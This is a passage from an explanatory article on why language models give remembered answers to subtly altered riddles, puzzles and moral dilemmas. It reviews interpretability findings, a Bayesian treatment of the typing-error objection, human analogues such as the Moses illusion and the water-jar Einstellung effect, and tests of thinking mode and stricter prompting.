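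Even trivial changes of phrasing can greatly affect how often a model gives the stored answer. With Qwen3-14B, replacing the question-and-answer format with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and prompt is not a stable property of a model. An error rate measured on one wording of the surgeon riddle may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on another.

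Developers' later training also changes how often models give the stored answer, though not always in the same direction. Training Mistral's Ministral models to follow instructions raised the rate by 21 points on average, while the later training of Qwen3 models lowered it by 13 points. McKenzie and colleagues had already noticed that some models trained to follow instructions were worse at copying a misspelt sentence. So next-word prediction can explain why models tend to give the stored answer, but not how strong that tendency will be in a finished chatbot.

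### What researchers have found inside the models

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a network that push the model towards the stored answer or the stated one. Much of this work concerns attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model computes the next one. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reports that a few heads had most of the influence on the answer when a prompt contradicted a known fact. Several pushed strongly towards the prompt's version, while two heads supplied almost 70% of the push towards the stored fact.

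The heads that favoured the stored fact attended mainly to the false word in the prompt, and they seem to have counteracted its effect. If the same thing happens with altered dilemmas, the model may process the word "dead" correctly and still suppress its effect on the answer.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced the finding that strengthening or weakening such heads changes how often a model gives the stored fact. But these heads don't control recall of every kind of fact. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), adjusting one head raised the share of answers taken from the prompt by 60% on questions about capitals. The same adjustment didn't work on a broader set of facts, apparently because the head dealt mostly with geography. A head like that is unlikely to explain why a model pulls the lever in an altered trolley problem.

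Fouilhé and colleagues also tracked when a model begins to favor one of the two answers. A network processes text in a series of layers, and they translated the state after each layer into a prediction of the next word. In every family of models they tested, a clear preference for one answer appeared only in the second half of the network. When the preference forms late, a developer might in principle detect the conflict between the answers before the model writes anything, though so far this has been tried only with simple facts.

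*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares questions that call for reasoning, such as arithmetic, with questions that call for recall, such as naming a capital. The researchers studied models from four families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the questions, averaged them for each group, and subtracted the recall average from the reasoning average. This gives a direction in the space of activations, and a question's position along it shows whether the model is processing it more like a reasoning problem or more like a memory test.

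The same direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects, formats and languages, so it probably reflects more than vocabulary. Hong and colleagues added this direction to the models' activations while the models answered questions. On exam questions that needed reasoning, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 29% to 45%, but Mistral 7B's rose only from 21% to 22%.

Hong and colleagues' most relevant result comes from comparing a well-known published set of school maths problems with a version that changes the numbers and other details. Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on the changed problems than on the published ones, where a slight push even improved it a little. They suspect that the published problems were in the models' training data and that the models were partly recalling the answers. That would fit the pattern in altered puzzles, where recall helps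 with the original but hurts with puzzles that only look like it.

The researchers also tried to correct individual mistakes. They took 184 questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong and that seemed to lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and shifted the activations towards the other side. Accuracy rose from zero to 21%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a score that starts at zero can only rise, and any disturbance might have changed some of those answers.

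*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate reasoning from recall, but asks whether that direction stays the same after further training. Hong and colleagues analyzed models at a single point in training, so their results can't answer that question.

None of these studies of model internals used an altered dilemma. The maths problems come closest, but changing their numbers doesn't change how to solve them, whereas stating that the five people on the track are already dead removes the reason for weighing lives. A moral dilemma also doesn't fit clearly on either side of Hong's boundary between recall and reasoning. Programming tasks, which need both, landed near the middle, and a discussion of the trolley problem might too.

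### Once an answer has begun

McCoy and colleagues write that one weakness resulting from next-word prediction is that a model can't change text it has already produced. A person who has written "the surgeon is the boy's mother" can cross it out, but a model can only write more after it. It can add a correction, but at least in ordinary prose, explanations follow a confident answer far more often than retractions do.

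Jeripity Venkata's experiment offers some evidence that an earlier answer has this effect. When the models first answered the factual question and then saw the false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 85.1% of the time instead of 99.1%, and GPT-5.5 followed it 84.0% of the time instead of 98.4%. Well-known facts held out best. Llama 4 Maverick gave up 85% of obscure facts but only 54% of famous ones. However, the second prompt also announced that a new source disagreed, which could have made the models more cautious whether or not they had already answered. (Here the caution was justified, since the new source was wrong.)

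Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tracked the process through longer reasoning. They altered competition maths problems and classic puzzles, split each model's reasoning into paragraphs, and measured whether each paragraph's wording was closer to a solution of the original or of the altered version. In reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original's solution grew as the reasoning went on. Accuracy changed little until that share reached about 40%, then fell sharply.

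This happened even when the model's early reasoning appeared to account for the change. Jang and colleagues had another language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of the model's reasoning reflected the altered conditions. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode passed this check in 96% of attempts but answered only 37% correctly, so most of its wrong answers followed reasoning that had passed the check.

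That is the best available evidence for the last two steps of the process, but it has weaknesses. Similar wording is a rough guide, because a correct solution to an altered puzzle can have a lot in common with the solution to the original. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal what determined its answer. The reply would look the same whether the change to the surgeon's sex was settled before the first word, with the explanation added afterwards, or emerged as the model wrote.

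### Is the model correcting the user's mistake?

The typing-error objection is a claim about probability. People do misquote riddles, and someone who gets one word of the surgeon riddle wrong probably wants the usual answer, so the remembered answer could be a sensible guess.

Experts make such corrections too, and doing so isn't a failure to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023) describes experienced mathematicians working from faulty statements of two fairly well-known theorems. They tended to rely on the definitions they remembered, mentally adding missing assumptions or correcting wrong ones.

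Spelling correctors use a formal version of the same idea. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) treats a typed sentence as a possibly altered copy of the one the typist intended (a "noisy channel" model) and looks for the most likely original. A very common sentence can be the best guess even when it differs slightly from what was typed.

Bayes' rule shows when this guess is reasonable. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that of every 100 people who send something very close to the surgeon riddle, 99 mean the famous version and one means the altered version, so the prior odds are 99 to 1. Suppose also that anyone who means the altered version types it correctly.

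If a person who means the famous version has a 2% chance of making exactly this edit by mistake, the odds that the user meant that version become 99 × 0.02 to 1, or 1.98 to 1. That is a probability of 1.98 / 2.98, or 66%. If the chance of the mistake is 0.1%, the odds are 0.099 to 1 and the probability falls to 9%. The two readings are about equally likely when the chance is 1%.

So even with overwhelming prior odds, the conclusion still depends on how likely a slip is to produce this particular edit, rather than just any mistake. The spelling model divides a typist's errors equally among the words that the intended word could have turned into. If a typist gets a word wrong 2% of the time and there are 20 such words, each has a 0.1% chance.

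It is easy to leave out a condition by mistake, such as the limit of two people on Williams and Huckle's bridge, but hard to add by mistake a statement that the parents have already consented. The objection is therefore strongest for omissions, which are the edits that matter least in ethics.

The calculation also doesn't settle how an assistant should reply. If there is a 66% chance that the user meant the famous version, there is a one in three chance that they meant what they wrote. A sensible assistant would answer the question as written and mention the famous version, or ask which one the user meant. The extra sentence is a small burden compared with the harm that advice on the wrong transfusion case could do.

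### How well the objection fits the evidence

Two experiments described earlier are evidence against the idea that models give the familiar answer mainly because they assume the altered words are mistakes. When Yan and colleagues assured models that each problem was correct, the gap between originals and altered versions narrowed only slightly. GPT-4o-mini barely changed its moral ratings when Schröder and colleagues told it that surprising words were not errors.

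Yan's guarantee did affect the models, making some so literal that they did worse on the originals. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score fell from 82% to 44%, and the team found that models would, for instance, question what "fair" meant when asked whether a game was fair. On the altered pictures, the guarantee raised GPT-4.5's score from 18% to 41%, so some models may make a substantial share of their errors because they assume the question contains a slip.

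Jang and colleagues got similarly mixed results with three hints based on the mistakes they had seen, including a statement that the problem had no typing errors. The hints raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered competition problems from 30% to between 36% and 43%. The model solved 73% of the original problems, though the altered ones may not be equally difficult.

Their study also contains the best evidence for the objection, because it includes reasoning in which models explicitly assume a mistake in the question. Jang and colleagues call this input distrust, and describe reasoning that attributes an unusual condition to a typing error or a bad translation. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model concluded that the pair must be only temporarily infertile, which turned the question into the famous one about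 how fast rabbits multiply.

But in the same study, this distrust also went further than Bayes' rule would support. One prompt stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model took this for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. The chance that someone would write such a sentence by accident is practically zero, so no reasonable prior could justify ignoring it.

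Many replies, including o3's to Ethan Mollick, don't mention a discrepancy, though a model may correct the question without reporting it. But some replies are hard to read as corrections. In the altered river crossing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the boat's new limit and still recommended several trips. A solver who thought the limit was a misprint would have used a different one.

Some apparent errors are inventive but valid answers to an ambiguous question, so they don't show that the model failed to read it. Jang and colleagues found that several of their edited questions had more than one plausible answer, and added instructions such as to find the simplest valid solution. Ambiguity can't explain the whole pattern, however, because Fascendini and colleagues accepted valid alternatives and still found a large drop in performance on altered riddles.

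Fascendini and colleagues also answer a broader form of the objection, which doesn't depend on typing errors. It holds that if nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, then it is rational statistical inference to look for a trick whenever a text resembles a riddle. They reply that calling this rational inference makes no difference, since models still don't check whether the content calls for a trick.

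The reply is right about the individual case, but that doesn't make the habit foolish. The parents refuse in most tellings of the transfusion story, so a model that answers as if they refused will usually be right about the versions it is given. It will still be wrong whenever the parents have consented, and its average accuracy won't help a family whose doctor asks about such a case.

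## Do people make the same mistake, and is it "fast thinking"?

People also give the familiar answer to a slightly altered question. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1940s, and the popular explanation today is "fast thinking". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the phrase famous, and his book helped inspire the Mount Sinai study. The comparison is only partly useful, because when researchers gave people and models the same altered riddles, the two groups went wrong in opposite directions.

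### The bat and the ball

In psychology, dual-process theory divides thinking into two kinds, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his book, Kahneman calls them System 1 and System 2. People use System 1 to complete the phrase "bread and...", answer 2 + 2 and notice hostility in a voice, all without effort. They use System 2 to work out 17 × 24, which takes concentration.

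On this account, System 1 constantly supplies impressions and System 2 usually accepts them, taking over only when something is difficult or surprising. System 2 therefore accepts a wrong answer if it comes to mind easily and nothing about it seems odd.

The standard example comes from *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005). A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

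Frederick found signs that 10 cents occurs even to people who get the answer right. Some of them had crossed out 10 cents and written 5 cents, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents and written 10. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed how tempting the wrong answer was.

People did far better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana cost 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents), but no wrong answer comes readily to mind. Much like a context-shifted version, this problem shows that people who fail the first one can often do the algebra.

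However, people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, the best-known example of fast thinking, aren't remembering the solution to another puzzle. They give that answer because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents.

### Critics of the two systems

Kahneman warned that his two systems are "fictitious characters" and that neither is located in any one part of the brain. He used them because readers can more easily follow a story about agents.

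Other psychologists object to the division itself. The theory is often taken to mean that a mental process is either intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, or the opposite of all four. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, report growing objections that this grouping lacks empirical support and contradicts established findings. For example, an experienced driver on an empty road steers with almost no effort, which fits System 1, but is driving intentionally and can stop at will.

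Defenders of the theory now make a narrower claim. Evans and Stanovich (2013) responded to complaints that the theory had too many versions, that its definitions were vague and that a single kind of process could explain the data. According to *Metareasoning*, a review of how people monitor their own reasoning, fast thinking is now defined by two features. It needs little working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and it runs to completion once triggered. It is usually fast, but speed isn't part of the definition. Evans and Stanovich also co-wrote *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018), a reply to the critics Melnikoff and Bargh.

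Experiments have also cast doubt on the idea that slow thinking corrects people's wrong intuitions. Researchers ask for a quick first answer and then let people reconsider. If good reasoning depended on correction, most people who ended up right should have started out wrong. In work by Bago and De Neys, summarised by the British Psychological Society, people corrected a wrong first answer only about 10% of the time, but gave the logical answer straight away about 30% of the time. *The Smart System 1* (2019) reports seven studies using the bat-and-ball problem that challenge the same idea. Time pressure makes sound answers less frequent, but only slightly, according to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*.

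### What "fast" means for a model

In this comparison, a language model that answers immediately behaves like System 1, and thinking mode adds something like System 2. Kahneman writes that System 1 sometimes answers an easier question than the one it was asked. A model does something similar when it discusses the original trolley problem instead of the altered one.

But a model uses the same network whether it answers at once or writes out its reasoning first, so it has no second system to switch on. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes thinking as a setting that a programmer can change from "low" to "high" on the same model. The higher setting allows more reasoning before the answer, and the network produces both the reasoning and the answer by predicting one word after another.

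The shared network doesn't by itself refute the analogy, since people have only one brain too. But psychologists tell the two kinds of thinking apart by signs such as limited working memory, interference from a second task and dilated pupils, and models have no obvious equivalent of most of these. Written reasoning gives a model somewhere to keep intermediate results, much as paper does for a person working out 17 × 24, but the model won't necessarily use the extra text to check its initial answer.

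o1's argument about the chameleons was orderly and explicit, and it came from the wrong puzzle. People make this kind of mistake as well. *Metareasoning* notes that slow thinking can go wrong when someone applies an unsuitable method of analysis. If a model spends pages adapting the wrong proof, calling its answer "fast thinking" misdescribes the error.

### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

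Most people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though many of them know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It is probably the closest human equivalent of the altered surgeon riddle, because people still give the usual answer after one word in a familiar text has changed.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. Participants knew that some questions might be unanswerable, but they still gave the familiar answer to 52.3% of the altered ones. The rate fell to 26.5% when they judged statements as true or false and the wrong name came at the beginning. The illusion disappeared when the wrong name was Nixon instead of Moses.

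Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments to test whether people make this mistake only because they are being cooperative or careless. They took most of their 40 general-knowledge questions from earlier research by Park and Reder. They altered half the questions each person saw and always offered an option such as "can't say". In the first experiment, 98 students chose the familiar answer to 49% of the altered questions.

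The second experiment tested whether people lacked the necessary knowledge. After the quiz, 200 people answered direct questions, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. Even when Speckmann and Unkelbach counted only the questions where people had shown they knew the correct name, the familiar answer made up 52% of replies. Motivation helped only a little in the third experiment, where students who could win or lose 30 cents on each question gave the familiar answer 8.1 times out of 20, compared with 9.6 for students with no money at stake.

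People might also notice the wrong name and answer the question they think was intended, which is the typing-error objection applied to humans. Reder and Kusbit had tested this earlier by telling some people to answer literally and others to ignore small mistakes. If people normally noticed Moses and replaced him with Noah, answering literally should have been easier because it skips the replacement. But their errors and response times suggested that it was harder, so most had apparently not noticed the name. Yan and colleagues similarly told models that the problems contained no mistakes, which also failed to remove most of the error.

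One explanation is that people check a question against memory only roughly. *The Moses illusion* describes a quick comparison, followed by a careful inspection of the words only if the comparison flags a possible mismatch. Moses passes the quick comparison and Nixon doesn't, because Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure who received divine commands involving water. An altered dilemma can similarly keep nearly all the words that point to the original, but a similar pattern of errors doesn't prove a similar mechanism.

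The comparison is also limited for ethics puzzles because missing the wrong name in the Moses question does little harm. "Two" is still correct about the animals on the ark, whoever took them aboard. In the altered trolley problem, the word "dead" determines whether there is any reason to pull the lever. People who overlook Moses might well notice that the five are dead, since the question is about saving them. People made fewer errors when the wrong name came first, which suggests that they catch more changes when their attention is on the changed word.

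### A habit learned from water jars

The Moses illusion comes from knowledge people already had, whereas Abraham Luchins created a habit in the laboratory, in experiments published in 1942. He gave people problems that involved measuring out an amount of water with three jars. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then use it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units.

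After several problems with the same solution, people got a problem with jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The practised method still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but it is much easier to fill the 15-unit and 3-unit jars and combine them. People kept using the practised method, according to Binz and Schulz's (2021) summary of the finding. This is the Einstellung effect, on which Kim and colleagues later based their medical questions.

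People who keep using the long method waste effort but still get the right amount of water, whereas a remembered answer to an altered puzzle is wrong. One of Luchins's problems is a closer match because the practised method fails. Its jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units, and the target is 25. The practised method gives 42, but filling the 28-unit jar and pouring out 3 units leaves 25.

A warning could weaken the habit. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half the people found the simpler solution after Luchins told them "Don't be blind." He wrote that the danger comes when "the habit masters the individual", and didn't think habits were bad in themselves.

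This kind of experiment can show cause and effect because the researcher decides who gets the practice. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil varied the number of practice problems, starting from none, and found that more practice led to worse later performance. Their result supports the idea that repetition can strengthen a misleading habit, at least in people. But these people had practised a procedure in the same session, whereas a model answering an altered riddle may be using a specific solution it stored during training.

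### Riddles with the trick removed

None of these experiments compared people with models on the same questions, but Fascendini and colleagues did in the Princeton study of June 2026. They gave people the same 30 riddles, and the same altered versions, that they gave the nine models. The altered versions had no trick but kept the style and length of a riddle.

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The usual explanation is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply the next day, so a solver who still brings up the horse has looked for a trick that the question doesn't need.

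In another riddle, a prisoner must choose between three doors, which lead to a room on fire, an assassin and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The third door is safest because the lion must have starved to death. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion last ate three days ago, so the remembered answer is wrong because the lion is probably alive and hungry.

The nine models had to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The 100 human participants each answered three original riddles and three altered ones on paper in a quiet room at Princeton, with brief explanations and no time limit. Nobody saw both versions of the whole set, so people had little chance to learn what the researchers were changing.

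| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct answers | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct answers | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: replies that looked for a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: replies that looked for a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The models were better than people at real riddles and much worse at questions that only resembled them. Among the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for an unnecessary trick. By contrast, 57.6% of people's wrong answers to real riddles came from taking the words too literally. The models got 67.9% right across both kinds of question and people got 65.8%, so the combined scores hide almost all of the difference.

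The accuracy figures include answers that use an unnecessary trick, as long as the trick works, such as saying that the cowboy rides out on Monday on a horse called Sunday. Under stricter scoring that accepted only the intended answers, people got 36.7% of the original riddles and 77.4% of the altered ones right. The models still did much worse on the altered versions.

The study by Fascendini and colleagues doesn't establish that people don't give remembered answers, because most participants apparently had none to give. It excluded trials in which someone already knew the riddle, but these were only 8 of the 600. A person who has never heard the surgeon riddle can't wrongly reply "his mother" out of habit. The study therefore compares models that had often memorised the original riddles with people who mostly had not.

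It does show that people are less likely than language models are to look for a trick just because a question sounds like a riddle. Adults know what riddles are like, even if these were new to them, yet they looked for a trick in only about one in nine altered riddles. This ability seems to develop early. Fascendini and colleagues cite work by Chu and colleagues in which children between three and seven gradually learned to tell questions that needed an inventive answer from questions that didn't.

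### When knowing the riddle makes it harder

To measure the effect of memory, Fascendini and colleagues compared how closely each model could reproduce a riddle with how well it answered the original and altered versions. After accounting for general differences between models and between riddles, each standard deviation of better recall was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version.

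If a model otherwise had a 50% chance of answering each version correctly, that much extra recall would raise its chance on the original to about 59% and lower its chance on the altered version to about 43%. The researchers didn't control what the models had memorised, so this doesn't prove that recall caused the effects. But we would expect these opposite effects if models were retrieving the old answer in both cases.

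The effect is modest compared with the 34-point gap in the models' average scores. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word, but its accuracy still fell from 73.5% to 50.7%. It may have been able to paraphrase many of the others. It may also have learned to answer anything written like a riddle as if it contained a trick, which would cause errors even when it hadn't memorized the text.

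Knowledge seems to have the opposite effect on people faced with the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite research showing that expertise makes people less likely to fall for it. But an expert knows much more than the wording of one question, and reciting a riddle is a poor measure of expertise. The contrast suggests that understanding a subject in detail may protect against an altered question, while remembering a fixed text can make the altered question more misleading.

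A model can memorise riddles and still answer most altered versions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, the same share as Claude Opus 4.6. When the riddles were altered, Claude's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 34.6%, while Gemini's fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. The researchers estimate that Gemini looked for a trick in 3.4% of the altered riddles.

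Thinking mode might account for the difference. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used it, and they left every model except Qwen3.5 at its default settings. But according to Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons at the "high" level by default and can't be set below "low", so it probably reasoned before answering.

The same doubt applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dropped from 94.3% to 47.0%. Google's *Gemini thinking* states that programmers can't turn thinking off for that model, though the model adjusts the amount and may have done very little on such short questions. The two Gemini results therefore make it unsafe to assume that all nine scores came from models answering immediately, but they don't establish that more reasoning solves the problem.

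### What a fair comparison would need

The analogy fits best if "fast thinking" means relying on whatever answer comes most readily. A person new to a riddle usually takes the words at face value, while a model that has memorized it often gives the original riddle's answer. If models had the same fast intuitions as people, we would expect them to do badly on the original riddles and well on the altered ones, but the reverse happened.

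A fair comparison would include people who know the original puzzles. Suppose the bat-and-ball problem is altered so that the bat costs $1.00, instead of $1.00 more than the ball, which makes the ball 10 cents. Only people who have learned the original answer, 5 cents, are likely to get this wrong. There may be many of them, since *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* raises the concern that Frederick's questions have become too well known.

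To test whether knowing the original puzzles causes errors on altered ones, researchers could follow Luchins and choose at random who learns the originals. Recruiting people who already know them wouldn't be enough, because they might also be unusually fond of puzzles and good at spotting tricks. One group would study the surgeon riddle, the trolley problem and the transfusion case, while another studied unrelated texts. Some days later, both would answer altered versions. If the first group did worse, knowledge of the originals must have caused the extra errors. Researchers could then use a check like Speckmann and Unkelbach's to confirm who still remembered the originals.

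The conditions would also have to match. At Princeton, people could take as long as they liked, while the models were told to answer with a single sentence of explanation. Researchers could test some people under time pressure and others without it, and give each model the same questions with thinking mode on and off, checking each model's settings. Both people and models should also see unaltered and context-shifted versions, so that researchers can tell whether errors come from a misleading memory or from a question that is difficult in any wording.

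The people tested on the medical cases should include doctors and students who have studied the standard dilemmas. If they overlooked the parents' consent about as often as the models did, a hospital could not assume that a human reviewer would catch the mistake. A doctor who had learned the same textbook case might recognise the familiar answer in the model's advice and agree with it.

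## Do longer reasoning, better prompts or newer models prevent the error?

Longer reasoning, stricter prompts and newer models have each reduced the error in some tests. None has eliminated it, and in one set of experiments longer reasoning made it worse. Nearly all the evidence comes from puzzles rather than ethics cases.

### The same model with thinking mode on and off

A fair test of thinking mode keeps the model the same and changes only the setting. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as part of a test of eight models on 100 short questions. In one question, the owner of a boat that needs repairs asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore. The short distance suggests walking, but the boat has to be at the dock. In another, someone whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the problem or call their provider.

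Thinking mode raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Opus's from 77.3% to 80.3%. Tang describes ten runs of each question, but the published totals are out of 300 answers per model, which would be three runs. The gains were therefore ten more correct answers for GPT-5.4 and nine more for Opus. Translating the questions into Chinese raised Opus's score more, by 6 points with thinking mode off.

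The effect varied between the test's 20 categories. Both models improved on questions about what a speaker really means. On questions that invite a stereotyped assumption, Opus gained 20 points and GPT-5.4 gained nothing. GPT-5.4 also lost 27 points on everyday physics. On questions that depend on the scope of a word such as "exactly", GPT-5.4 gained 13 points and Opus lost 20. Tang suggests that further reasoning sometimes leads a model to abandon a correct first answer. That may happen, but each category has only five questions and 15 answers, so a 20-point change is a difference of three answers.

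Most of Tang's questions test for habitual assumptions and aren't altered versions of famous puzzles, and a model can do well on them but badly on altered puzzles. Opus solved more than three quarters of Tang's questions but only about a third of the altered riddles in the Princeton study. One stereotyped assumption Tang gives as an example is that a surgeon is male. The original surgeon riddle relies on the same assumption, so having memorised that riddle would help a model answer a question that relies on it.

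### When more reasoning made things worse

Jang and colleagues used altered versions of classic puzzles. In one, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, so the driver can just park in an empty one. In the original puzzle, a hotel with infinitely many rooms is full, and the manager makes space for a new guest by moving every other guest along by one room.

They ran each question 16 times in their main experiments. For four models, they could compare thinking mode on and off:

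| Model | Altered puzzles, off | Altered puzzles, on | Altered competition maths, off | Altered competition maths, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 52% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 43% | 21% |

On the puzzles, three of the four models did at least 20 points worse with thinking mode on. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, it nearly always recognized the altered condition at first. Its shorter replies did so in only 84% of cases but reached the right answer more often. Jang and colleagues use the term "reasoning rigidity" for this tendency to slip back into the usual solution.

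Even with thinking mode off, the prompt told every model to reason step by step. The experiment therefore compares short and long reasoning, and doesn't show that a model would do better with none. The 80 puzzles are variations on ten ideas, so a model that kept giving the familiar answer on two or three of those ideas could lose many points.

The maths results are less trustworthy because some answers in the key are wrong, so a model can lose marks for reasoning correctly. In one sample problem, the equation is (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and the key lists the solutions as 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution. Another problem is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters are the digits 1 to 9 in some order and the first six letters stand for consecutive numbers. The key lists 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 6/504, or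 1/84.

Jang and colleagues also made Qwen3-32B stop reasoning and answer after about 2,000 tokens. Its accuracy on the altered competition problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%. So a user can't choose the right limit without already knowing whether the problem has been altered.

More reasoning sometimes helped. Raising the reasoning effort setting on OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high increased its score from 27% to 39% on a second set of altered maths problems. Another study, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), concludes that using more computation for reasoning remains promising but may also reinforce faulty patterns of reasoning.

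Comparisons between different models mostly favour the ones built to reason. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 got wrong. Malek and colleagues found that altering a puzzle reduced o3's performance less than o1's or GPT-4o's. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in their training as well as in their use of reasoning, so these results don't show how turning on thinking mode would affect a given model. The effect seems to depend on the model, so a hospital would have to test its own model in the setting where it planned to use it.

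### Thinking mode and moral verdicts

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared instant and thinking answers to 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, minor taboos, and current disputes such as predictive policing. Five models judged each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts.

Thinking mode changed few verdicts: 1% each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. It changed the models' stated ethical theory more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

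This study measures shifts in verdict, not errors on altered dilemmas. It has no answer key, so a changed verdict could be an improvement or a mistake. A model that gave the remembered answer in both modes would show no shift. All five models approved of pulling the lever in the standard trolley problem, so asking them about the version in which the five people are already dead would have been informative.

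The study does test some changes that shouldn't matter, varying details such as a person's nationality, religion or occupation in ten cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten cases without thinking mode and in one with it. With thinking mode, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two inconsistent verdicts to one. These differences amount to only one or two cases, and some of the details, such as a criminal record, could be relevant to a moral judgement. Still, thinking mode made none of the five models less consistent on this test.

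The amount of reasoning in "thinking mode" also varied widely between models. Claude used an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per answer, about a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Gemini's "instant" setting still allowed minimal reasoning. Claude's verdicts may have stayed stable only because it barely reasoned more in thinking mode.

Madur adds that models have almost certainly seen the classic scenarios in training, so their agreement on easy cases may come from memory.

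### Telling a model not to rely on memory

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran the fullest test of prompting on altered puzzles, using 149 variants of 25 originals. They first tested eleven models with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step, then with a much stricter prompt.

| Model | Altered puzzles solved | With the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | – |
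| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | – |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% | – |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

The researchers don't give individual scores for the six commercial models under the stricter prompt, but they report that the group improved by about 10%. If that means percentage points, a gain of that size would bring o3 to roughly 70%. The best models were almost perfect on the original puzzles, so the prompt would have closed perhaps a quarter of the gap between the original and altered versions.

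The prompt has three stages. The model first reads the problem twice and lists what it is given, then works through it step by step, and finally checks that its answer fits the question. The prompt also forbids outside knowledge, memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations that the text doesn't state. If something is missing, the model should say that it can't solve the problem. The first stage is much like Anthropic's precaution for Claude 3.7, which told the model to quote every premise of a classic puzzle.

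One altered puzzle shows what these rules are meant to prevent. Three ants at the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. Ants that all walk clockwise can't meet head-on, so the probability of a collision is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, which is correct for the original puzzle, where each ant chooses a direction at random. One reply explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The correction is understandable, because nobody can randomly pick from one option, but the stricter prompt would forbid it.

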